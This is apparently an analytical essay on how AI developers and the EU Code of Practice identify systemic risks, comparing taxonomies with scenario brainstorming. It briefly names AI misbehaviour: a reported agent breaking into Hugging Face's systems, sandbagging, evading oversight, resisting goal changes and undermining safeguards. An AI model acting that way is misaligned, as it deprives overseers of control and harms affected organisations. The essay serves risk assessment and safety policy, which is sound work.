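Almost any serious harm fits one of the five types, so the Code adds examples for the provider to draw on, including major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, public mental health, concentration of power and non-human welfare. The provider must also consider incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and information from the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and its Scientific Panel of independent experts. The Code suggests sources for background research, such as incident databases, expert panels and community consultations.

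The four specified risks are:

- **chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model helps people carry out attacks or contributes to accidents
- **loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model
- **cyber offence:** the model makes large, sophisticated cyberattacks possible
- **harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers

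The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate", so the provider decides both. One provider could write a single scenario for cyber offence while another writes fifty.

That choice affects the later steps. Testers have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenarios could. A provider may also treat a new model as "similarly safe" to an older one and skip some duties, such as giving outside evaluators free access to it. One condition is that the provider foresees no materially different scenario for the new model, and a provider that puts less effort into imagining scenarios can meet this condition more easily.

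### Thirty-seven sources of risk

For the second step, the Code lists 37 possible sources of systemic risk and notes that there may be others.

| Kind of source | Entries |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | Offensive hacking; help with CBRN and similar weapons; serious and persistent infringement of fundamental rights; manipulation, persuasion and deception; autonomous operation; learning new tasks; long-term planning and forecasting; reasoning about itself, including whether it is in a test; evading human oversight; copying or improving itself, or modifying the environment it runs in; automating AI research; handling several media, such as text and video; using tools; controlling physical systems |
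| Propensities (10) | Misalignment with human intent; misalignment with human values; using capabilities in harmful ways; making things up or misinforming people; discriminatory bias; unreliability; lawlessness; resisting changes to its goals or seeking power; colluding with other AI systems; failing to coordinate, or conflicting, with other AI systems |
| Affordances and other sources (13) | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; release strategy; level of human oversight; how easily people can remove its guardrails; how easily the model could leak or be stolen; poor infrastructure security; number of users; balance between attackers and defenders; vulnerability of the surroundings it affects; lack of explainability or transparency; interactions with other AI systems; inappropriate use |

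Unlike the PRA for AI taxonomy, this list has a category for propensities. Several entries also concern people around the model, such as how many malicious users there might be and how motivated they are.

However, the provider starts from types of harm and uses the sources to analyse risks that are already on its list. This is closer to backward chaining than to a scan, because the process has no step in which the provider takes the 37 sources one at a time and asks what each could lead to. In the electricity example, the team found the mass disconnection by starting from speed and scale, which correspond to "scalability" among the sources. A provider that considered scalability only when analysing risks it had already listed could miss a hazard like this, though a careful provider could also scan the sources.

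### What the definition filters out

A systemic risk must have three characteristics. It must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, it must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model. The case for treating a risk as systemic is stronger if the risk grows with the model's capabilities or its reach, develops quickly, triggers other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people or events cause disproportionate harm.

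Suppose the developer of the supplier's model does think of a mass disconnection. It would happen quickly, and a single billing error could trigger it. But a much weaker model could also carry out 200,000 mistaken disconnections, so the developer could reasonably decide that the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities and drop it from the list. The risk of the agent raising its own disconnection cap is more likely to stay on the list, especially if many suppliers use the same model, because raising the cap takes better reasoning.

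In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the drafters urge the Commission to make clear that these obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. This limit keeps providers from spending time on harms that any chatbot could cause, but it also lets a provider drop a hazard before analysing it fully.

A provider also has reasons to drop borderline risks. For each risk it identifies, it has to write scenarios, run state-of-the-art tests, model the risk, estimate its probability and severity, monitor it after release and justify accepting it. A fifth risk could add months of work, and the provider itself judges whether it qualifies.

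The main check on this is the Model Report, in which the provider must tell the AI Office how it searched for risks beyond the specified four. The relevant measure doesn't explicitly require a list of the risks the provider considered and rejected, although a reviewer would find that list very useful. The provider can send the report through a secure channel instead of publishing it, so outsiders may never see it.

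### Testing for what the list lacks

Measure 3.2 requires some open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour without following a fixed set of questions. The provider does this testing to better understand each risk it has already identified. The testing could also reveal hazards that nobody had listed, but testers who explore a model's hacking abilities are more likely to discover a new way to hack than to notice that the model encourages lonely users to stop seeing their friends.

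If they do notice, the provider should consider the finding the next time it identifies risks. It has to repeat the full process if it has reason to think its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools or customers are using it very differently. It normally also has to update the report on its most capable models every six months, but can reuse earlier work that still applies.

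Information from real use could fill some of the gaps. In July 2026 the AI Office discussed with signatories how such information could support their risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Standardised safety benchmarks could also help, although someone has to think of a danger before writing a benchmark for it. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), writing for the Commission's research centre, want policymakers to encourage such benchmarks so that people can identify systemic risks more effectively.

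The Code partly accounts for risks that this process misses. When providers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin for the limits of their assessment, and the Code suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been. A provider whose last search missed an important risk would therefore have a reason to widen its margin.

### What the EU can enforce

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and that Meta did not sign at all. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements in another way.

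Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce those requirements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the office can demand information, request access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. The office prefers to begin with technical discussions with the provider.

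The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the safety requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Those are all easier to check than how well a developer searched for risks. An official can ask whether an outside evaluator tested the model, but can't easily tell whether a list of risks is missing any.

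Detailed guidance would help with this, but the European Commission doesn't seem to have published any on Commitment 2, the part of the Code that covers risk identification. For Commitment 8, on who within a company is responsible for managing risk, the Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a checklist. A similar document on identification could specify how many scenarios are enough, or whether providers should record the risks they reject. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, has drafted a sample company framework based mainly on the Code, with a section on risk identification, but doesn't recommend the framework or consider it state of the art.

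Providers also depend on the AI Office and the Scientific Panel to warn them of new risks. In July 2025, the Code's drafters complained that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for watching the frontier of AI development. They asked for a foresight unit and for 100 people in the AI safety unit. A year later the safety team had 38, according to Soares. The Scientific Panel has 60 experts but is very new. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel first met in person on 23 November 2026.

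### How developers choose what to track

OpenAI has two relevant frameworks. It published the newer one in May 2026 to explain how it meets legal requirements in the EU and California. At the time, OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that meets all five criteria below. The examples in the last column are invented.

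| Criterion | What it requires | What it could exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Somebody can identify a causal pathway to severe harm | A harm that spreads through society in ways nobody can yet trace |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for the harm | People slowly becoming worse at judging evidence |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | 200,000 homes losing power for a day |
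| Net new | Nobody could cause the same harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | A fraud that criminals could already run just as cheaply |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it | Biased diagnoses that build up slowly but that hospitals can correct |

Another five capabilities are research categories, which OpenAI studies but does not track as closely: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (underperforming in tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

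These criteria help OpenAI choose between risks that somebody has already suggested, but they do little to help it find new ones. To find them, OpenAI relies on what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research and on feedback from academics, other experts, industry bodies and governments. The first version of the framework also had a workstream for finding "unknown unknowns". The part of the 2025 version on choosing categories includes periodic reviews but no such workstream.

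OpenAI's newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, comes closer to claiming a systematic search. It says that OpenAI uses "a variety of structured processes" to identify systemic risks, but doesn't describe any of them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat. What follows is mostly the same account of a holistic assessment. OpenAI identifies exactly the four risks that the Code specifies, and its definitions of cyber offence and CBRN follow the Code's almost word for word. Outsiders can't tell from the document whether OpenAI searched widely and found nothing else that qualified, or started from those four risks.

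The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives some reason to expect a longer list, because it includes threats to fundamental rights, as well as the same four, among the large-scale harms that providers must address.

Listing a risk doesn't guarantee that a company will assess it thoroughly either. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of the four risks, but calls its approach to the fourth, harmful manipulation, exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. This seems to conflict with the Code, which requires providers to estimate every identified risk and define measurable tiers for the specified four. Within CBRN, OpenAI mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. It argues that nuclear weapons also require scarce materials and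 classified knowledge, and that nobody can fully study the nuclear threat outside a classified setting.

Still, the Code's list may have had some effect. OpenAI included harmful manipulation in the document it wrote for regulators, although it is not among the eight categories in the company's Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind also added harmful manipulation to the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, according to Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind updates AI safety framework for advanced risks*. The framework now defines a critical capability level, or threshold, for models that could systematically influence people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The same update strengthened measures against models that resist their operators' control. Digital Watch describes a more refined process for assessing threats but does not mention a method for finding new ones.

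### Are short lists a mistake?

OpenAI concentrates on a few risks partly because it believes that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. It also sets a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many lesser harms through other safety work. A short list also makes strict commitments more practical. If a model reaches the "critical" level in a tracked category, OpenAI has committed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company could hardly define and test such a threshold for each of the 61 aspects in PRA for AI.

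Recent events also support the choice of categories, since the short lists covered the most alarming developments of the summer. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soares notes that this combined loss of control and cyberattacks, two risks that policymakers had long recognised. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the critical level for cybersecurity.

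This is weaker evidence than it seems. Companies test heavily for the risks they track, so they are more likely to notice those risks than others. Slow changes in how people think or work are also less likely to show up as incidents. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups calling for firm enforcement, told Soares that regulators shouldn't ignore biological and loss-of-control risks just because no visible warning shot has occurred. The same reasoning applies to risks that aren't on the list.

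The criterion that a risk must be measurable is the most worrying one for hazard identification, because how easily people can measure a risk has little to do with how large it is. The criterion does make sense for thresholds, since a company can't act on a threshold it can't measure. OpenAI's research categories reduce the problem by including some poorly understood risks, but only those that somebody has already thought of.

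The companies are probably right to study only a few risks in great depth, but their public frameworks lack evidence that they looked broadly before choosing those few. With little effort, a developer could offer some of the assurance that Lewis and colleagues wanted from reactor analysts by publishing the full list of risks it considered, with a sentence on why it set each one aside. OpenAI could do this in its rewrite of the Preparedness Framework, which was under way in August 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the existing framework, which largely dates from 2023.

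## Do people find more hazards with a taxonomy than by brainstorming scenarios?

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether people find more hazards of general-purpose AI with a taxonomy than by brainstorming scenarios. To test this, researchers could give some teams a taxonomy such as the one in PRA for AI, ask others to brainstorm scenarios without one, and have every team assess the same system for the same length of time. For now, the best evidence comes from experiments on brainstorming templates, on catalogues of security threats, and on how well people can list their own goals.

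Finding "more" hazards can also be judged by number, novelty, quality or time taken. Suppose one team at the electricity supplier lists 60 hazards, 40 of which are versions of the agent disconnecting the wrong house. Another team lists 12, including the electrician's accident. The first team did better on number and probably worse on novelty. Novel hazards aren't always good ones, since some are novel only because they could never happen. And if the first team took three times as long, the second might have caught up given the same hours. Most of the experiments measure only one or two of these four.

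### Templates for brainstorming about AI

*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports the AI experiment closest to this question. Teams of about five people listed the benefits and risks of a chatbot companion app that offers emotional support. Some teams had a blank canvas, and others used one of two templates.

In the Futures Wheel, a team writes "chatbot companions will become mainstream" in the middle of the canvas and asks what would happen next. It then asks the same question about each answer until it has three rings of consequences. In Empathy Mapping, a team picks two people, one it finds easy to relate to and one it doesn't, and fills in what each sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels about the app. Both templates give people a fixed set of questions but no list of places where harm might start or end,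 so neither is a hazard taxonomy.

Five raters then scored each risk. Govers and colleagues drew the raters from a pool of 90 people recruited online, who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week.

| Method | Average number of risks | Plausibility (out of 5) | Severity (out of 5) | Novelty (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank canvas | 67 | 3.72 | 3.34 | 1.79 |
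| Futures Wheel, first ring | 33 | 3.69 | 3.40 | 1.83 |
| Futures Wheel, second ring | 50 | 3.55 | 3.44 | 1.71 |
| Futures Wheel, third ring | 28 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 1.80 |
| Empathy Mapping | 78 | 4.03 | 3.61 | 1.90 |

The Futures Wheel teams listed 111 risks on average, compared with 67 for the teams with a blank canvas. The extra risks were no more novel, and the raters found them less plausible the more steps removed they were. That isn't necessarily a fault in the method, since a consequence of a consequence depends on more things happening. The Empathy Mapping teams listed only 11 more risks than the blank-canvas teams, but their risks scored higher for plausibility, severity and novelty. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether a researcher counts the risks or compares their scores.

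These numbers come from very few workshops, so one talkative or well-informed team could have changed them a lot. They also average workshops with and without an AI assistant. The assistant's instructions included six categories of risk, so even some of the blank-canvas teams could get help from a taxonomy. Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the assistant, but its use still makes the templates harder to compare. Comparing them also wasn't the main purpose of the experiment.

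The templates' ranking also changed with the system. When other teams considered an AI system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants, Empathy Mapping produced 54 risks on average and the Futures Wheel 34. Govers and colleagues had dropped the blank canvas from this comparison because the templates did better on the chatbot, so it's unclear whether either template helps with a specialised system, where a team without the right expertise most needs help.

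Another experiment suggests that the examples people see first make a large difference to how many risks they find. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026), some teams started from risks suggested by practitioners, while others started from the output of a simulation in which AI agents played people with a stake in the system. The first group found 15.6 risks per team and the second found 21.1. Both found 5.2 immediate consequences per team, so the extra risks were all later, more indirect ones. The difference was especially large for socioeconomic and environmental harms, where the first group found 2.4 risks per team and the second found 5.6.

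The paper's explanation is that practitioners' examples anchor people on well-known risks. This is plausible, but both groups had examples to start from, so the experiment can't show whether the practitioners' list was better or worse than no list. Anchoring would still matter for PRA for AI, because assessors are supposed to fill in the lower levels of its taxonomy partly from existing catalogues and incident reports. A taxonomy full of familiar examples could lead people to think of more like them.

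### What people leave out when they work from memory

Decision researchers have a neater way to measure what people miss, because they can ask about things people already know. In *Generating Objectives* (2008), Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney had participants list their objectives for an important decision, then mark every objective that mattered to them on a longer list. Participants had left nearly half of the objectives they marked off their own lists, and considered the missing ones almost as important as those they had written down.

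The comparison may overstate the list's benefit a little, because people easily agree that something matters once somebody has suggested it. But participants would have given the objectives they left out much lower ratings if those objectives had all been trivial. The result suggests that people can know and care about something important and still not think of it when asked, and a hazard forgotten in this way would be an unknown known.

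The same researchers tested several remedies in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010). They thought people missed objectives partly because they didn't consider a wide enough range, and partly because they didn't think hard enough about each part of it. Showing people category names increased the number of objectives they listed without lowering the quality. So did warning people that they had missed important objectives and challenging them to do better. Other remedies, such as showing sample objectives, helped less.

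This is probably the best experimental support for using broad headings, and it also supports Standards Malaysia's preference for general prompts over specific ones. The warning's success is harder to count in favor of taxonomies, because a warning requires no list. A facilitator could tell a brainstorming team that teams usually miss about half of what they know, then ask for another round. If a taxonomy team finds more hazards than a brainstorming team that stopped when people ran out of things to say, some of the advantage may come from having a reason to continue.

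People can recognise their own objectives when they see them, but they may not recognise a hazard that depends on facts they don't know. A category called "bodily structure" won't help a team think of the electrician if none of them knows that people ask suppliers to turn off the power before rewiring a kitchen.

Research on groups suggests an easier improvement, which is to have people list ideas alone, without waiting for a turn to speak. Govers and colleagues cite Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe's *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), which compared possible reasons why groups do worse than the same people working alone. Having to wait for a turn mattered more than fear of criticism or leaving the work to others. When Diehl and Stroebe put people in separate rooms but still made them wait for their turn, the number of ideas fell by about half.

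This doesn't favour taxonomies over scenarios, because a team that discusses 61 aspects together also has to take turns. It does suggest that assessors should write down hazards alone before they discuss each heading. Splitting up the task can also help. In *Process Structuring in Electronic Brainstorming* (1996), Alan Dennis and colleagues found that groups who typed ideas into computers produced more of them when they received a question in parts rather than whole. A taxonomy splits up the task in much the same way, though anyone can divide a question into a few parts without a theory of what every intelligent system needs.

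### Catalogues of security threats

Security researchers have tested something closer to a hazard taxonomy. In *The role of catalogues of threats and security controls*, De Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues asked 15 air traffic management professionals to assess a remotely operated control tower, in which controllers watch a runway through cameras and may handle more than one airport. Five security experts worked without a catalogue, another five people had an aviation catalogue of 32 threats, and the last five had a general catalogue of 621 threats that ran to about 2,500 pages. Everyone worked alone, over two days.

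Independent experts rated the quality of the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). Counting threats would not have measured quality, because anyone with a catalogue could have copied out dozens, relevant or not. De Gramatica and colleagues concluded that people with a catalogue but no security expertise did as well as security experts without a catalogue.

A later analysis of the experiment found the comparison inconclusive. The experiment compared six people with five, and the statistical tests showed neither a clear difference in quality nor a clear match. An experiment this small can easily miss a real difference, so failing to find one doesn't show that there isn't one. A clear match would have been a remarkable result for the electricity supplier, which has plenty of people who understand meters and few who understand AI.

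The later analysis did find an effect among the security experts. The four who had a catalogue scored higher than the five who didn't, both for the threats they identified and for the safeguards they proposed. This is about the most direct evidence on the question, because it compares people with similar expertise doing the same task with and without a list. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only nine people, and the markers agreed with each other only moderately.

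In another version of the experiment, 18 master's students worked in pairs, all with one of the two catalogues. The students thought the aviation catalogue was more useful than the general one, but there was no clear difference in the quality of their work. One professional without a catalogue noticed that people nearby were getting lost in the general one and kept returning to the same two or three entries.

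Before these experiments, the researchers interviewed 20 air-traffic specialists, and some of the more senior ones said they would rather brainstorm first and then use a catalogue to check for gaps. This order lets people write down their own ideas before the catalogue's headings can influence them. However, the experiments didn't test this order, and a tired team may treat the catalogue check as a formality.

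### How much of a list people use

Analysts can also miss a threat that is on the list. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured how often this happens with STRIDE, a widely used list of six kinds of security threat. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny having done something), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through a system, identify which kinds of threat apply to each part, and then consult more specific examples.

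In the main part of the study, 41 master's students in ten teams analysed a system for publishing newspapers online. Two security experts then compared each team's report with the threats in STRIDE's catalogue that applied to the system.

| | Average per team | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 21.1 | 8 | 53 |
| Missed threats | 38.7 | 2 | 52 |
| Incorrect threats | 4.9 | 1 | 15 |

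The teams therefore found a little over a third of the threats on average, even though they had the catalogue in front of them. About four-fifths of what they reported was correct. The best team missed only 2 threats, so it was possible to find nearly all of them, but that team also reported the most incorrect ones. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed only if it was in the catalogue, so the share the teams found was even lower if the system had threats that the catalogue left out.

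The teams had about 50 pages of documentation, a complete diagram, several lectures on the method, and a catalogue with specific examples, which is more help than an assessor of general-purpose AI is likely to have. Most rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and they didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more threats, perhaps because they better understood what the search involved.

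The teams took 33 minutes of work per correct threat, not counting write-up time. Teams that spent more hours did not reliably find more threats. It is therefore risky for a regulator to judge an assessment's quality by how long it took, though this is tempting when the quality itself is hard to judge.

The students' accuracy also depended on the heading. They understood repudiation least, and listed about as many incorrect threats as correct ones under it. They often wrote threats that were too vague to check or could not realistically happen in the system. Assessors could easily have the same trouble with the more obscure headings in PRA for AI.

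Every team used STRIDE, so the study can't show whether they found more threats than they would have by brainstorming. It does show that people who go through a list won't necessarily find most of what is on it. How much they find can also depend on how they use the list. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) reports that in an earlier experiment, the share of threats people caught depended on which of two ways they applied STRIDE, but their accuracy and speed did not.

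### Going through everything, or starting with the worst

Assessors with a list still have to decide whether to work through all of it or concentrate on the parts that seem most dangerous. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared these approaches in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*. Seven professionals at a vehicle manufacturer analysed a phone app that installs new software in a vehicle's control units. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, checking each part of the system and ranking the threats afterwards. A team of four first decided what most needed protection, then looked only for threats to that. Each team had six hours.

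The team that started with the most serious risks found twice as many high-priority threats and described its attack scenarios in more detail. The other team found more medium- and low-priority threats. It also finished early, so lack of time doesn't explain why it found fewer high-priority threats. A longer version of the study, *Finding security threats that matter* by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, added a second company and found that the two approaches produced the same number of threats in a given time.

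The extra team member could explain some of the difference at the first company, and two teams are too few to support a firm conclusion. But the result suggests that a full sweep has a drawback. Assessors using PRA for AI are supposed to begin with the pathways that seem most severe, which should help them find the serious hazards they already half expect. The systematic part of the scan may mostly add less serious hazards.

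I find the counterargument fairly strong for AI. The engineers knew what an attacker would want from a vehicle, so they could judge early on which threats were serious. Assessors of a new general-purpose model know much less about this. In the electricity example, nobody would have ranked the clerks' slowness as important until the team raised the number of copies and saw what the clerks had been preventing.

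### The case for starting from stories

Scenario brainstorming looks much better when the people writing the scenarios know the situation first-hand than when a room of similar people say whatever comes to mind. An electrician who imagined an ordinary day at work with the supplier's agent might think of the reconnected meter within minutes, while the team with the taxonomy needed three passes and some luck to find it.

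The results for Empathy Mapping fit this. Of the methods that Govers and colleagues tried, it is the closest to writing a story, because teams imagine how a particular person would experience the chatbot. The risks teams found with it were also the most plausible, severe and novel. Its six headings make it more structured than pure brainstorming, since people must consider what someone hears as well as what they feel. But these headings concern a person's life, whereas most of the headings in PRA for AI concern a machine's abilities.

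Other researchers have asked larger and more varied groups to write scenarios. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2024), Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger collected scenarios about the use of generative AI in news from 119 news consumers, technology developers and content producers. The scenarios covered familiar worries such as disinformation, but also effects on jobs and well-being. The groups expected somewhat different harms, so an assessment by developers alone would have lost some of that variety. Govers and colleagues also describe *Judgment Call*, a card game in which players review a product as imaginary users, for example by writing a one-star review from someone whose privacy it has violated.

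Another advantage of stories is that they come with a setting. A hazard such as "loss of privacy" could mean many things, but a story has to include who lost what, and how. Govers and colleagues asked their teams for this kind of detail. They considered "mental health" too vague for a developer to act on, and gave "sycophantic relationships with the companion" as a specific enough example.

None of these studies compared the stories with what the same people would have found using a taxonomy. They show that scenario writing can produce a wide range of hazards if the writers are varied, but they don't show that the range is wider than a taxonomy would produce.

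### Where stories mislead

The hazards that come to mind first are usually vivid or recent. A team that met in August 2026, a few weeks after an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, would very likely have begun with agents that hack their way out of a test. That is a reasonable start, but the team could easily have spent the whole afternoon on it. People can also fixate on an early idea and keep producing variations of it. A list gives them a reason to move on, though the STRIDE teams show that many people will still miss the threat in an entry.

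Detailed stories also seem more likely than they are. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The second group gave higher estimates, which can't be right, because every future that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

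This bias also affects PRA for AI. Assessors write each hazard as a risk pathway, a detailed story with several steps, and then estimate how likely it is. One pathway, in which a patient's ventilator loses power, requires five things to go wrong, from the agent removing the patient from the medical register to nobody noticing in time. If each step has an even chance of following the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of about 3%, but an assessor who has just written it out may feel that it is much more likely.

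Assessors can reduce this bias by estimating the probability of each step separately and multiplying the results. The bias is less serious when they are only looking for hazards, because an improbable story can still lead them to something worth checking, such as the agent's permission to edit the register. It matters more when a team has time to study only a few pathways and picks the ones with the most convincing stories.

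### What the developers of PRA for AI say about it

Wisakanto and colleagues argue for their taxonomy mostly by pointing out the weaknesses of other methods. They criticise six in detail: safety benchmarks, model evaluations, red teaming (in which testers attack a system to find its flaws), companies' scaling policies, safety cases and audits. They argue that evaluations rely on a limited set of harm scenarios chosen in advance, that red teams don't cover the range of threats systematically, and that audits tend to include few threat models. Much of this criticism is fair, but the six methods don't include scenario brainstorming, and their faults don't show that a taxonomy is the best remedy.

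The project's website also rates assessment methods as high, medium or low on criteria such as coverage of threats to society, guidance for exploring them, and attention to severity. It concludes that probabilistic risk assessment has the most balanced performance. The website attributes the ratings to expert analysis, but it defines the levels only broadly, with high meaning strong or comprehensive, medium meaning partial, and low meaning minimal or none. It doesn't describe how the raters applied these definitions, how many raters there were, or whether they agreed. The developers also chose the criteria and designed their method to do well on several of them. The ratings are therefore a useful summary of the developers' aims but weak evidence that the method meets them.

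The praise from outside reviewers is somewhat better evidence, since the reviewers came from established fields of risk assessment and also had criticisms. But they were judging the design, and people can misjudge how much a method helps them. The students in the air-traffic study, for example, preferred the aviation catalogue but didn't clearly do better work with it.

The website also lists ways the method could fail. For example, predefined categories and examples might anchor assessors and keep them from considering unconventional scenarios. The experiment with practitioners' examples raised the same concern, and the developers don't report testing for this effect.

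### What a direct test would need

A direct test would take only 360 person-hours of participants' time. Researchers could recruit 30 teams of four people, describe the same AI agent to all of them, and give each team three hours to look for hazards. Ten teams would scan the taxonomy. Ten would brainstorm, and researchers would warn them halfway through that they had probably missed a lot, so that they had a push to continue, as the taxonomy teams would. The last ten would brainstorm first and then use the taxonomy to look for gaps, as some of the air-traffic specialists recommended.

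Judges who didn't know which method each team had used would then merge the duplicates and rate the remaining hazards. They could count a hazard as novel only if it was missing from existing databases, so teams wouldn't get credit for copying. The judges should also be independent of the researchers running the study. In the user study for *Farsight* (2024), a tool that prompts people to think about the harms of an AI application, four of the seven raters were authors of the paper.

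In *Farsight*'s study, participants listed harms on their own before using the tool, and afterwards did so again for a similar application without it. A study of PRA for AI could use the same design to test whether scanning the taxonomy once makes people better at thinking of hazards without it. This would matter to a company that can do a full assessment only once a year but changes what its agents are allowed to do every week.

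## What do taxonomies leave out, and why do their users fail to notice?

People who work from a list often don't notice what is missing from it, even when they've been told it is incomplete. The best-known evidence comes from experiments about cars that won't start.

### Estimating from a shortened list

In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into branches, such as battery problems and fuel problems. One group of students saw a full tree, with six named branches and a seventh for all other problems, and two more groups saw trees missing three of the named branches (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, *Facts vs. Fears*, 1980). The researchers told all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility, and asked them to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start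 and estimate how many of the delays each branch caused.

A student who noticed that ignition problems were missing should have counted them under "other". The share given to "other" on a shortened tree should therefore equal its share on the full tree plus the shares of the missing branches.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | What "other" should have been | What people gave it | Share of the missing failures they moved to "other" |
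|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

People blamed the branches they could still see for most of the failures that belonged under the missing ones. For example, students who saw the first shortened tree blamed the battery for 43% of delays, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree.

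Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved 41% of the missing failures to "other" and the students who saw the same tree moved only 16%. But the groups were small, and the mechanics still failed to account for more than half of the missing failures.

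In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. This is a problem for Kaplan and Garrick's proposal to estimate a probability for "other", since people seem likely to estimate it far too low.

The experiments are limited evidence about hazard identification. The researchers compared people's estimates with other people's estimates, not with repair records. They also asked participants for percentages, and people asked to search for missing causes might have noticed more of them. But gaps in an AI taxonomy are probably harder to notice than the gaps in the experiments, because nearly every driver has heard of ignition trouble, while few assessors know all the ways a new AI system could cause harm.

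Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, consider three possible reasons for the effect. People may not think of causes that aren't in the tree. They may be unsure where one branch ends and another begins, and so count an ignition fault as a battery fault. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. The last reason seems less likely in the original experiment, because the researchers had warned people that the tree was probably incomplete. The effect appeared despite that warning, which is a reason not to expect much from the similar warnings that usually accompany AI taxonomies.

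*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject made more accurate and less biased estimates from a shortened tree, but they still didn't fully adjust for what it left out.

The way a list divides its subject also affects people's judgement. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people considered a branch more important when they saw it split in two. An assessor using PRA for AI could therefore judge reasoning to be a larger source of danger than biology mainly because reasoning has more entries.

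### How examples narrow the search

Examples can limit people's thinking too. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith gave designers a problem, such as designing a coffee cup. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, half the designers first saw a picture of an example design and the other half saw only the problem. Those who had seen the picture copied its features unusually often on all four problems tested. They copied some features that contradicted the task's instructions, even after the researchers had told them not to repeat the example's features. Later experiments found the same effect, called design fixation, in experienced designers, but their results conflict on whether instructions can prevent it.

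Teaching people about the effect may work better than telling them what to avoid. In *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave three of the same problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams that had learned about fixation copied fewer features than the control teams. If the lesson had no effect, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 40. But results from 12 student teams can't show how long such a lesson would help professionals.

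Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may anchor on the categories or examples in PRA for AI in the same way. An assessor who has just read the workbook's example of a profitable scam will probably think of other scams.
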